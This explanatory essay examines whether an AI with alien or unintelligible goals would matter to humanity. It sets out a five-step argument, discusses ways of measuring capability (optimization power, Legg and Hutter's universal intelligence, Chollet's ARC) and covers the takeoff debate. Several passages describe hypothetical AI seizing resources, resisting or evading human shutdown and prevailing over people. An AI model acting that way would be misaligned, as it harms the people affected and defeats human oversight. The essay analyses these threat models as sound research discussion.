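# Whether an AI that pursues unintelligible goals better than humans pursue theirs matters to humanity

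## The question and the argument in five steps

An artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle be very good at achieving goals that no human understands. Writers on the long-term risks of AI disagree about whether such a system would matter to humanity. Those who think it would rely on an argument about how capable agents affect the world around them, whatever their goals.

Suppose that a machine in a desert quarry sorts gravel, melts some of it into glass rods, and lays out rods and stones in patterns that run for kilometres. Mathematicians look for a code in the patterns and engineers look for a function, but neither group finds one. Yet the machine is superb at the work. It designs a better conveyor when one breaks, finds a cheaper supplier when gravel runs short, and completes more of what it starts than any company or government does. One natural reaction is that this concerns nobody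 but the machine. Another is that the patterns take water, electricity and land, and that the machine is better at getting these than the people who live nearby.

### Goals and capability

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else the agent wants. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one for the pleasure of the work and the other to get a table.

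An agent can have a goal in this sense without feeling anything. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit a target. The missile is dangerous whether or not it can really want things. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page about existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, uses a slightly more formal test and calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Humans pass this test, even though their preferences are often inconsistent.

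An alien goal is a final goal unlike those humans have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictures human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to other people, are close neighbours in that space. A creature from another planet would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

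Capability is how well an agent achieves its goals across many real situations, whatever the goals are. If success at one particular goal were enough, very simple things could count as *superintelligence*, the usual word for intelligence far beyond the human level. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* describes an agent whose only goal is never to act. It would succeed almost everywhere, and it would do better than humans, who eventually have to act in order to eat. By the same reasoning, a rock would be superintelligent if it had the goal of behaving like a rock. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid this result by defining intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in general, in a wide range of environments, and capability needs the same breadth. A capable agent would still do well if someone gave it a different goal. The quarry machine,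 which can design conveyors and negotiate with suppliers, plausibly would, but the rock would not.

### Three senses of "unintelligible"

Some alien goals, such as counting sand, are easy to understand. When people call a goal unintelligible, they may mean that it is unknown, that it seems pointless, or that they lack the concepts to state it.

An unknown goal is one that observers have not identified, though they could state it if told. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes an AI that watches a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby. From that one episode, the AI cannot tell whether the firefighter wanted to save the child, get warm or get some exercise. People watching a machine face the same difficulty in identifying its goal, and more observation may resolve it.

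A goal seems pointless when observers can state it but cannot see why anyone would want it. Yudkowsky and Soares invent a species of intelligent birds that feel, as deeply as humans feel anything, that a nest should hold a prime number of stones, such as thirteen but not nine. A human reader can understand this rule completely and still not care about it. Their other example is a machine that makes tiny cubes of titanium. A person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would think hard about how to make them, however boring the cubes were. The machine does the same thinking without a family to feed. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that people may call its goal arbitrary and it could say the same of theirs, but neither judgment would change the practical situation.

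An inexpressible goal cannot be stated in concepts humans have. Tegmark gives the example of a colony of ants that builds a robot with human intelligence to help with the anthill. In time the robot may take up interests that no ant could understand, even with patient explanation. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues, more technically, that human and machine concepts overlap only in part, so machines have some that people lack. It proposes coining new words for them. Where that works, people can state the goal after all, though it may then seem pointless to them. But it can work only if the listener is able to learn the new word, and the ants are not.

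The distinction affects how much people could predict. Anyone who knows that a machine's goal is to make titanium cubes can predict that it will seek titanium. If the goal is unknown or inexpressible, people can rely only on what holds for nearly every goal. Bostrom thinks this still allows some predictions, because some intermediate aims are useful to almost any agent. The quarry machine could belong in any of the three categories, and nobody in the story can tell which.

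### Relevant and harmful

Something is relevant to humans if it makes a large difference, good or bad, to how human lives go. People need not find it interesting or admirable, and it need not notice them. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam point out in *What is intelligent life?* that a virus all but halted human travel in 2020 without any notion of what humans are.

Whether such an AI would harm people is a separate question from whether it matters to them. The quarry machine might build a huge solar farm, sell the surplus electricity for next to nothing and make the whole region rich. It would then be relevant and, for the time being, beneficial. Bostrom allows that promoting human welfare could be an agent's best way to achieve a strange goal, but warns that the agent would change its conduct as soon as a better way became available. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually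 do* goes further and questions the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, is likely to use power against human welfare. If that doubt is sound, it weakens the case for expecting harm but does little to weaken the case for relevance, because people who flourished because it served the goals of a far more capable system would depend heavily on that system.

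AI Impacts sets out a related argument with a much stronger conclusion, that superhuman AI would by default bring about a future as bad as extinction. That conclusion depends on assuming that people will build such AI, that they will make no special effort to reduce the risk, and that the AI's preferred outcomes would be terrible by human standards. An argument only that such AI matters to humanity doesn't require these assumptions.

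### The five steps

1. An observer can judge an agent's capability without understanding or sharing its goals.
2. A very capable AI could have alien goals and keep them.
3. Pursuing most such goals changes things that people depend on.
4. Where aims conflict, the more capable side tends to prevail.
5. So such an AI matters to people, whether or not they understand it.

The conclusion is conditional, because step 2 claims only that such a machine could exist, and no other step implies that anyone will build one. The words "most" and "tends" also make the conclusion probabilistic, so a particular machine with a particular goal might be an exception.

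Step 4 addresses the objection that people would switch off a machine whose side effects were unwelcome. If they could always do so, a machine that drained the local river would be only a brief nuisance. If the side effects were welcome, step 3 would be enough to make the machine relevant, because nobody would want to stop it.

### Why a definition is not enough

In Tegmark's much shorter version, intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, so a superintelligence is "by definition much better" than people at accomplishing its goals and "will therefore prevail". The Future of Life Institute's page on AI myths gives a nearly identical version of the first part and adds that the goals may be anything.

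The first part is true by definition, but getting from "better" to "prevail" requires two facts about the world. The two pursuits must get in each other's way (step 3), and the advantage in capability must outweigh whatever the other side has (step 4). A skilled stamp collector and a bad gardener can live next door to each other for years without either prevailing over the other, because their pursuits don't conflict.

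Elsewhere in the same excerpt, Tegmark does give reasons for step 3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so even an AI that wanted only to play Go as well as possible would have a reason to turn the Solar System into a computer. People flood anthills to build hydroelectric dams without any malice toward the ants. The anthill example is persuasive because the same valley cannot hold both a reservoir and a dry anthill, a fact that is not part of any definition of intelligence.

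For step 4, Tegmark invites the reader to download a chess engine and try to beat it. The reader will lose, but chess is a special case because its rules set the players' goals against each other and give both sides the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a game with unequal pieces. It puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale of playing strength and a grandmaster at about 2,500. If a pawn is worth roughly 200 points, losing a queen should lower AlphaZero to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should win easily. The estimate for the queen is scaled up from the value of a pawn rather than based on games played at those odds, so the size of the handicap is a guess. Still, it is hard to deny that a large enough head start can cancel out superior skill, and people would start with control of the land, the power stations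 and the armies.

AI Impacts gives several more reasons to treat the question as quantitative. The AI should be compared with humans who have the latest technology, including other AI systems. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can outplay a careful human at tic-tac-toe or design a fork twice as good as existing ones. It is unclear how much room there is in the tasks that decide conflicts, such as strategy or weapons design. Intelligence is also only one of the things that help an agent gain power, and AI Impacts sees no established reason why it should always outweigh the others.

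The short version also invites confusion between two meanings of "intelligence". Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers slide between intelligence as a set of cognitive abilities and intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in general, and that the confusion "does a lot of deceptive work". A machine may be intelligent in the first, narrower sense because it reasons better than any human, but people would still have to find out whether it can achieve its goals in a world of banks, courts and power cuts.

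### The sceptic's view

Sceptics first question the word "better". Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. For Desmond and Haslam, intelligence is a label people have given to a mix of traits that helped their own ancestors thrive. Grasses have spread across the planet without planning. A mantis shrimp sees colours that humans can barely imagine and strikes with enormous force, and there is no reason to think that human skill at checkers would matter to it. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, adds bats, clocks and light bulbs, which all do things no person can but aren't called superhuman because people are used to them. On this view, a living machine with a new and baffling talent would be one more form of non-human life.

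Anyone who accepts these points can apply them to the quarry machine. It is excellent at making patterns, just as a tree is excellent at being a tree. A skill at something no human values concerns humanity no more than the tree's skill does, and ranking the machine above people judges them by a goal that only the machine pursues.

An AI that excels at pursuing unintelligible goals may still affect people's lives, though the sceptic is right that this excellence gives nobody a reason to admire it or defer to it. Flooding a valley for hydroelectricity harms the ants there even though they can't understand the project. Scaruffi grants that some non-human life, such as viruses and ticks, is dangerous. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written partly in answer to Kelly, seems right to reply that some sets of skills, whether called higher intelligence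 or just a different style of thinking, let an agent reshape the environment it shares with people and serve its own values there more effectively than people serve theirs. Such an agent would need to outperform people only at the tasks that matter for predicting and influencing the world, though according to the post, the slow work of obtaining and refining raw materials might still hold it back.

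The comparison with the tree also fails if the agent can resist people. When a tree's roots crack the foundations of a house, the owner can cut it down, because the tree cannot foresee this, hide or get legal help. A conflict with an agent that could do those things might not end the way people want, even if its goals made less sense than a tree's. The sceptic would still be right about a machine whose goal kept it inside the quarry and gave it no use for anything outside, which is why the word "most" in step 3 is important.

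### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1, on judging capability, mainly requires conceptual analysis, including attempts to define optimization power, which is how improbable an outcome an agent can reach when outcomes are ranked by the agent's own goals. Step 2 is partly philosophical. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If true, it would show that a very capable AI with alien goals is possible, but Bostrom says it would not show how easy it is to give an AI such a goal. Only experiments on trained systems can reveal what goals training tends to produce.

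The main theoretical support for step 3 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Researchers can study it in mathematical models and check it roughly against the history of how humans, in pursuing their goals, have affected other species. That history is also relevant to step 4, though no other species built humans or had a chance to inspect them first. Observing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of the day, gives more direct evidence of how capable machines are and how they act when their aims differ from people's. Much also depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level capability to far beyond it, because people would have far more time to use their head start if takeoff lasted decades than if it lasted a month.

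## Measuring capability without reference to human goals

The first step of the argument is that an observer can judge an agent's capability without understanding or sharing its goals. People often judge each other this way. Someone who thinks golf is a waste of time can still use its scoring rule to tell a good golfer from a bad one. The machine in the quarry has no scoring rule, so any measure of its capability needs one that comes from something other than human taste.

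### Optimization power

Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), takes the scoring rule from the agent itself. First, list everything that could have happened, in order of the agent's own preference. Then find what did happen, count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much (including that one), and divide by the total number of outcomes. If all outcomes are equally likely, the result is the chance that a random pick would have suited the agent just as well. These chances quickly become tiny, so Yudkowsky converts them to bits with a logarithm:

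optimization power in bits = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes)

Each extra bit means that the agent hit a target half the size.

Suppose a street has 20 lamps, each lit or dark, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. A caretaker prefers more lit lamps to fewer. If all 20 are lit, no other pattern is as good, so the caretaker has reached one outcome in 1,048,576, which scores 20 bits. With one lamp out, 21 patterns are at least as good (the 20 with a single dark lamp and the one with none), and the score drops to about 15.6 bits. Setting each lamp by a coin toss would typically light about ten, which scores less than one bit.

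Now suppose that a machine's goal is the pattern lit, dark, dark, lit, dark, lit, lit and so on to the end of the street, and that it ranks other patterns by how closely they match. Nobody can see the point of this goal. If we swap the words "lit" and "dark" for every lamp that is dark in the pattern, the machine's task becomes the caretaker's. A perfect match still scores 20 bits, and one wrong lamp still lowers the score by about 4.4 bits. Any relabelling that gives each outcome its own new name leaves the scores unchanged, because each outcome still has the same number of outcomes ranked above it. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone else understands the ranking.

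The formula depends on what we expect would have happened anyway. Counting patterns treats them all as equally likely, but Yudkowsky allows unequal weights in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from the following month. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, describes the weights as a default distribution, meaning the probabilities we expect if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If each lamp on a neglected street has only a one-in-four chance of being lit, a fully lit street scores 40 bits and a fully dark one only about 8. Any relabelling then has to move the probabilities along with the ranks. Two observers with different expectations will give the same agent different scores, but only because they disagree about how likely each pattern is, which doesn't depend on what streets are for.

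### When nobody knows the ranking

If observers know an AI's goal but see no point in it, they can still rank outcomes by that goal and calculate how well the AI did. This is harder when the goal is unknown. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes using part of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and part to infer how good it is at getting it, then checking both guesses against what it does next. Without that check the method is worthless, because it could credit any object with skill. For example, someone could toss a coin 30 times, claim that the coin wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. The inferred goal must be simpler than a list of the events it explains, and it must predict some events in advance.

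Predictions of this kind can be accurate even when the individual steps are unpredictable. A spectator who could not guess a single move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could still have predicted that it would win the game.

Nobody can write down the ranking for an inexpressible goal, so the full calculation is impossible. *Optimization* suggests looking at how well the agent solves smaller problems. Suppose explorers find alien machinery in space, with flexible superconducting cables that carry enormous currents at high temperatures. The explorers may not know what the electricity is for, but they can see that the cables are an extremely good way to move it. Similarly, an engineer can test the quarry machine's new conveyor against other conveyors without knowing why the gravel has to move. Such tests cover only tasks that people already know how to score, so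 they are more likely to underestimate the machine's abilities than to overestimate them.

People may also fail to recognise a good plan. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would have had to switch it on to learn that it cools a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. An observer who judges a much more capable agent by its plans will therefore tend to underrate it, and the sign of this mistake is that the plans keep working better than expected.

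### Rarity, difficulty and luck

An agent can get a high score in bits without doing anything difficult. A commenter called Toby makes this point under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008. Suppose a program has to print ten million bits. In one task the bits must all be the same, and in the other they must form an MP3 file of a nice song. Only two outputs solve the first task, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs solve the second, so solving it scores less, although writing a song is plainly harder than printing ten million zeros.

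Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that does it. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit random outputs and be told "right" or "wrong". That seems correct, but it means that optimization power measures how rare a success is and not how difficult it is to achieve, which depends on who is searching and how.

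The score also depends on how specific the goal is. If a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, an agent that cares only about whether it is lit can never score more than one bit, even if it seizes the power station to keep the lamp on. So it makes little sense to compare a machine's total bits on its own goals with humanity's total on human goals. A fairer comparison gives the machine and a group of people the same set of varied tasks, regardless of whose goals the tasks serve.

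Repeated tests also help distinguish capability from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16,777,216 has reached a 24-bit outcome by buying a ticket, but the win is no reason to expect that person to win the next lottery or to be good at fixing conveyors.

Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two conditions to optimization power. "Cross-domain" means the agent succeeds at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and "efficient" means it does so without using enormous resources. He includes the efficiency condition mainly because of evolution. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, some 10⁴⁴ experiments. Human engineers with that much time and that many attempts would do far better.

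Capability, in the sense that matters for the five-step argument, requires only the first condition. A machine that drains a river wastefully leaves the town downstream as dry as one that drains it efficiently. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Optimization*, where the idea of a powerful optimization process is enough to discuss whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale.

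### Wealth, resources and prices

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, doubted that optimization power had much to do with intelligence, because wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. For example, a billionaire who wants an ice rink in the desert can pay someone to build it without knowing how to freeze water.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide optimization power by the resources used. Hanson replied that dividing makes little sense. A random search illustrates the problem. An agent that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best can expect to reach roughly a one-in-1,024 outcome, or 10 bits, with 1,024 tries, and about 20 bits with 1,048,576 tries. Its method is the same, but bits per try fall by a factor of 512, so by that measure the agent becomes hundreds of times less intelligent when it is given more time.

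Hanson proposed using a production function instead. Economists use production functions to describe how a system's output on a task depends on all its inputs and features. A factory's production function shows how many chairs it makes with a given number of workers, machines and planks, and how many more it would make with one extra worker. For an AI, the inputs might include computing time, data, money and access to laboratories. An observer could ask how much better the AI would do with twice the money, or compare it with people who had the same budget.

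In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by resources was "handwaving" and gives a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. A blind searcher would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40, while the second mind used only twice as many operations as the first. Yudkowsky would settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs cannot be ranked.

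But Yudkowsky does not accept that economics has solved the problem. Economists usually add up different inputs and outputs by what they sell for. Yudkowsky objects that this only leaves the job of valuing them to investors such as hedge funds, and if those investors judge badly, prices will be wrong. Information is especially hard to value because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. It is also hard to infer values from an agent's behaviour. If a machine trades two units of processing power for one unit of memory, memory may be twice as useful, or the machine may be bad at using its processors.

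For an agent with alien goals, this reply rules out prices as a measure of output. Nobody would pay anything for the quarry machine's patterns, so its output has a market value of zero, however well the machine works. Gross domestic product adds up output at market prices, so it would leave out the patterns too.

But a production function doesn't have to use prices. Hanson meant his criticism to hold even if output is measured in Yudkowsky's way, by how far the agent narrows down the possible outcomes. An observer could score the machine's success by the machine's own ranking of outcomes and list its inputs separately as electricity, gravel, money and hours. The resulting set of curves would show things a single number cannot, such as what would happen if the machine became rich. The machine's wealth is part of the problem for anyone worried about the river, whether or not it is a sign of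 intelligence.

### Reward across all possible environments

Legg and Hutter's measure deals directly with breadth by including a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they based their definition on what most psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common, then expressed it mathematically.

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins turn out to be biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

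An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action, or into probabilities for the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that turns the same history into probabilities for the next observation and reward.
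- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

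The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that gets half the available reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 64 times as high on the pair as an agent that gets none in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one.

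Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. People reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and agents that also favor simpler explanations score higher on the measure.

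This gives sensible results for some familiar machines. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. But the measure weights simple environments extremely heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

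Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. But a definition can be useful even if people can only approximate the score it defines.

### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on the reference machine. A reference machine is like a programming language, and a task that takes one short command in one language may take a page in another. A translator program of fixed length can convert one language into the other, so complexities differ by at most a constant. For many purposes that constant doesn't matter, but in Legg and Hutter's formula complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

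Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the bias can be. In one of their examples, the agent's first action sends it permanently either to "heaven", where it gets full reward, or to "hell", where it gets none. They give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so any agent that happens to choose heaven scores above 0.999, however it behaves afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001. A more elaborate version sends the agent to hell as soon as it departs from a fixed routine. With the right reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

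These reference machines are contrived, and a natural one might behave better. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the machine with the fewest internal states. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test from programs sampled at random on one simple machine. The results made sense and stayed much the same after minor changes to the machine, but Legg and Veness had tried only one machine, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

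To judge whether an AI matters to people, however, we should measure its capability in the environments that come up in the world it shares with them, such as quarries, markets, courts and computer networks. A clever choice of reference machine can give a rock a high intelligence score, but the rock still can't trade in a market. Limiting the environments in this way gives up Legg and Hutter's ambition to measure intelligence in every possible universe, but Step 1 doesn't need that because it is about how well an agent can do in this one.

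The measure is also limited to agents that seek reward. Each environment sets a goal through its reward signal, which tests flexibility because the same agent has to pursue very different things in different environments. But an agent with an alien goal of its own may have no interest in the reward. The quarry machine might sit through thousands of Legg and Hutter's games without making an effort, because none of them involves glass rods, and its low score would show only that lack of interest. The tester would have to offer something the machine can use, such as gravel or electricity, or else watch it at its own work.

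### Chollet's case that intelligence is always specialised

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist. If he is right, it would be a mistake to look for a measure of capability across all goals. In his view, humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a pair of eyes on a moving head. The AI systems of the time were narrower still, and could play Go or sort photographs into categories but do little else.

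Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, there are exactly four functions that give either 0 or 1 for each of two inputs, A and B. A player sees the function's value for A and has to guess its value for B.

| How the player guesses B | A=0, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=1, B=1 | Correct |
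|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
| Opposite of A | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |

Every method is right about the value at B half the time, because whatever the player has seen at A, one of the two remaining functions has a 0 at B and the other has a 1. With more inputs and more complicated methods the table gets bigger, but the result is the same.

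The result depends on giving all four functions equal weight. Suppose the two functions with matching values each turn up 40 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each. Guessing "same as A" is then right 80 per cent of the time and guessing the opposite 20 per cent, while the two constant guesses stay at 50. The theorem therefore does not cover a world in which some patterns are more common than others. Weighting also matters in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of it, but some agents can do better than others on the original because it gives simple environments extra weight.

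### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that the real world is orderly in just this way. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2). This is one half before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails.

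If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would be pointless, because even after a thousand heads in a row the next toss would still be fifty-fifty. But if a coin has a stable bias, the rule's estimate soon approaches it, whatever it is. If the coin turns out to be fair, the estimate settles close to one half and, as Yudkowsky points out, the rule loses very little.

Methods can also be more or less general. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for one kind of coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin and works for all the others too. A person can also detect a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't. The most general of these is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that can learn any pattern a short program could produce, though no real computer could carry it out. Each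 handles a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, and none has to work in a world of pure noise.

On this view, the human brain is specialised in something very broad. People can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors ever lived, because experience is still a guide to what happens there. Yudkowsky allows that the part of the human brain that controls movement may not be adaptable enough to control eight arms, but people sitting at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Humans also have nuclear weapons, which octopuses lack, and Yudkowsky writes that anyone who would rather not call that a gap in intelligence can "call it what you like".

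This last point matters most for step 1. Chollet is right that ranking two agents requires saying which problems count. Once someone names the problems, such as getting energy, moving materials, predicting opponents and surviving in new places, humans clearly rank above octopuses. Humans use their power to build things that make no sense to an octopus, and this does not change the ranking.

Chollet also argued, without relying on the theorem, that intelligence can't be what gives an agent power, because exceptionally intelligent people do not have exceptional power over their circumstances. In a response to the essay, posted on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and gave the sad career of the prodigy William James Sidis as an example. But Barak also thought that simulating a large population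 of average people at high speed would accelerate science. Yudkowsky objected that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from differences among people about what a very different mind could do. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days, without any human games, and played far better than any person. No human prodigy could have done that, but Go has fixed rules and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, which it can't do with a court case or a power station. The example undermines the use of human geniuses as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how far a machine could surpass them in settings without those advantages.

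### Chollet's later position

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and practice. Skill alone is not enough, because a developer can produce almost any level of it by adding training data or built-in knowledge. This is close to Hanson's complaint about wealth, with data in place of money. Chollet still held that the range of tasks must be human, and designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around things that nearly everyone understands, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

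In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on the first version of the test, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. Chollet called this a breakthrough but not AGI, because o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. His criterion for AGI is that nobody can still come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The organisers released a harder version in 2025 and then previewed a third, due in 2026, which replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. They also plot scores against the cost of each task, a simple form of the curve that Hanson wanted.

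Much of the 2017 case no longer holds after this change. Its picture of AI as a collection of narrow tools is out of date, now that a single model can write software, translate novels and prove theorems. The no-free-lunch theorem plays no part in the new definition, which treats generality as a matter of degree. The 2017 case is still right that anyone measuring intelligence should say which tasks count and what help the system had, and that learning something new is better evidence of capability than doing something familiar well.

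The human range of tasks suits Chollet's purpose of comparing machines with people, but it is a poor test of an agent with alien goals. A machine whose goals don't involve coloured grids might do badly at them and still be very good at acquiring land. A better test for the machine in the quarry would be to change something it relies on, for example by closing the only road in, and time how long it takes to get the gravel moving again.

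## Takeoff defined by what an AI can achieve

A measure of capability describes an AI at one moment, but writers on takeoff want to know how fast capability could rise and how people would notice. Some track what an AI can achieve, and others track economic growth. The choice matters for an AI with alien goals because measured economic growth depends on what people pay for.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

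The idea of a runaway takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design a better one still, and machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

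An AI can keep improving itself without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose its first redesign adds 10 points to its score on a test. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each instead adds 10 per cent more than the one before, ten redesigns add about 159 points and the gains keep growing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats takeoff as a question about these returns, meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

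Good's argument applies whatever the machine's goals are, and whether or not anyone would buy what it makes. A better designer would be as useful to a machine that arranges gravel as to one that cures diseases.

### Two graphs of history

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether such a loop could let a single AI project overtake the rest of the world. They called a very rapid takeoff "foom". Their posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), show that they disagreed about what to measure as well as what would happen.

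Hanson measured growth in population and in the use of resources, which he called "realized capability". By that measure, growth has accelerated greatly three times, with the arrival of the first humans, farming and industry. Hanson used past accelerations to estimate how fast the economy might grow after the next one, whatever caused it. Yudkowsky described the estimate as an economy that doubles every month.

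Yudkowsky replied, "You are drawing the wrong graph". He wanted to plot the optimization power that goes into designs against the quality of the designs that come out. A process that reliably produces working cars has a lot of optimization power, however many cars it makes, because randomly rearranging the same atoms would almost never produce anything that even rolled. He argued that the optimizer hardly changed through most of history. Scientists built on each other's discoveries, but nobody redesigned the human brain. An AI that redesigned itself would feed its output back into its input, and its progress over time could then look nothing like past growth.

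He also gave an example in which population is a misleading guide to ability. A new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy than the old kind and is 20 per cent better at hunting. It displaces the old kind, but the territory has no more rabbits than before, so it supports fewer wolves. Anyone who judged hunting skill by the number of wolves would conclude that it had declined.

Hanson did not see how Yudkowsky could be confident in abstractions he had not connected to historical data. Yudkowsky answered that he used them only for easy questions, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils in rocks hundreds of millions of years too old for them. But he also counted as easy the question of whether the returns to optimization fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff, and much of his disagreement with Hanson was about that question.

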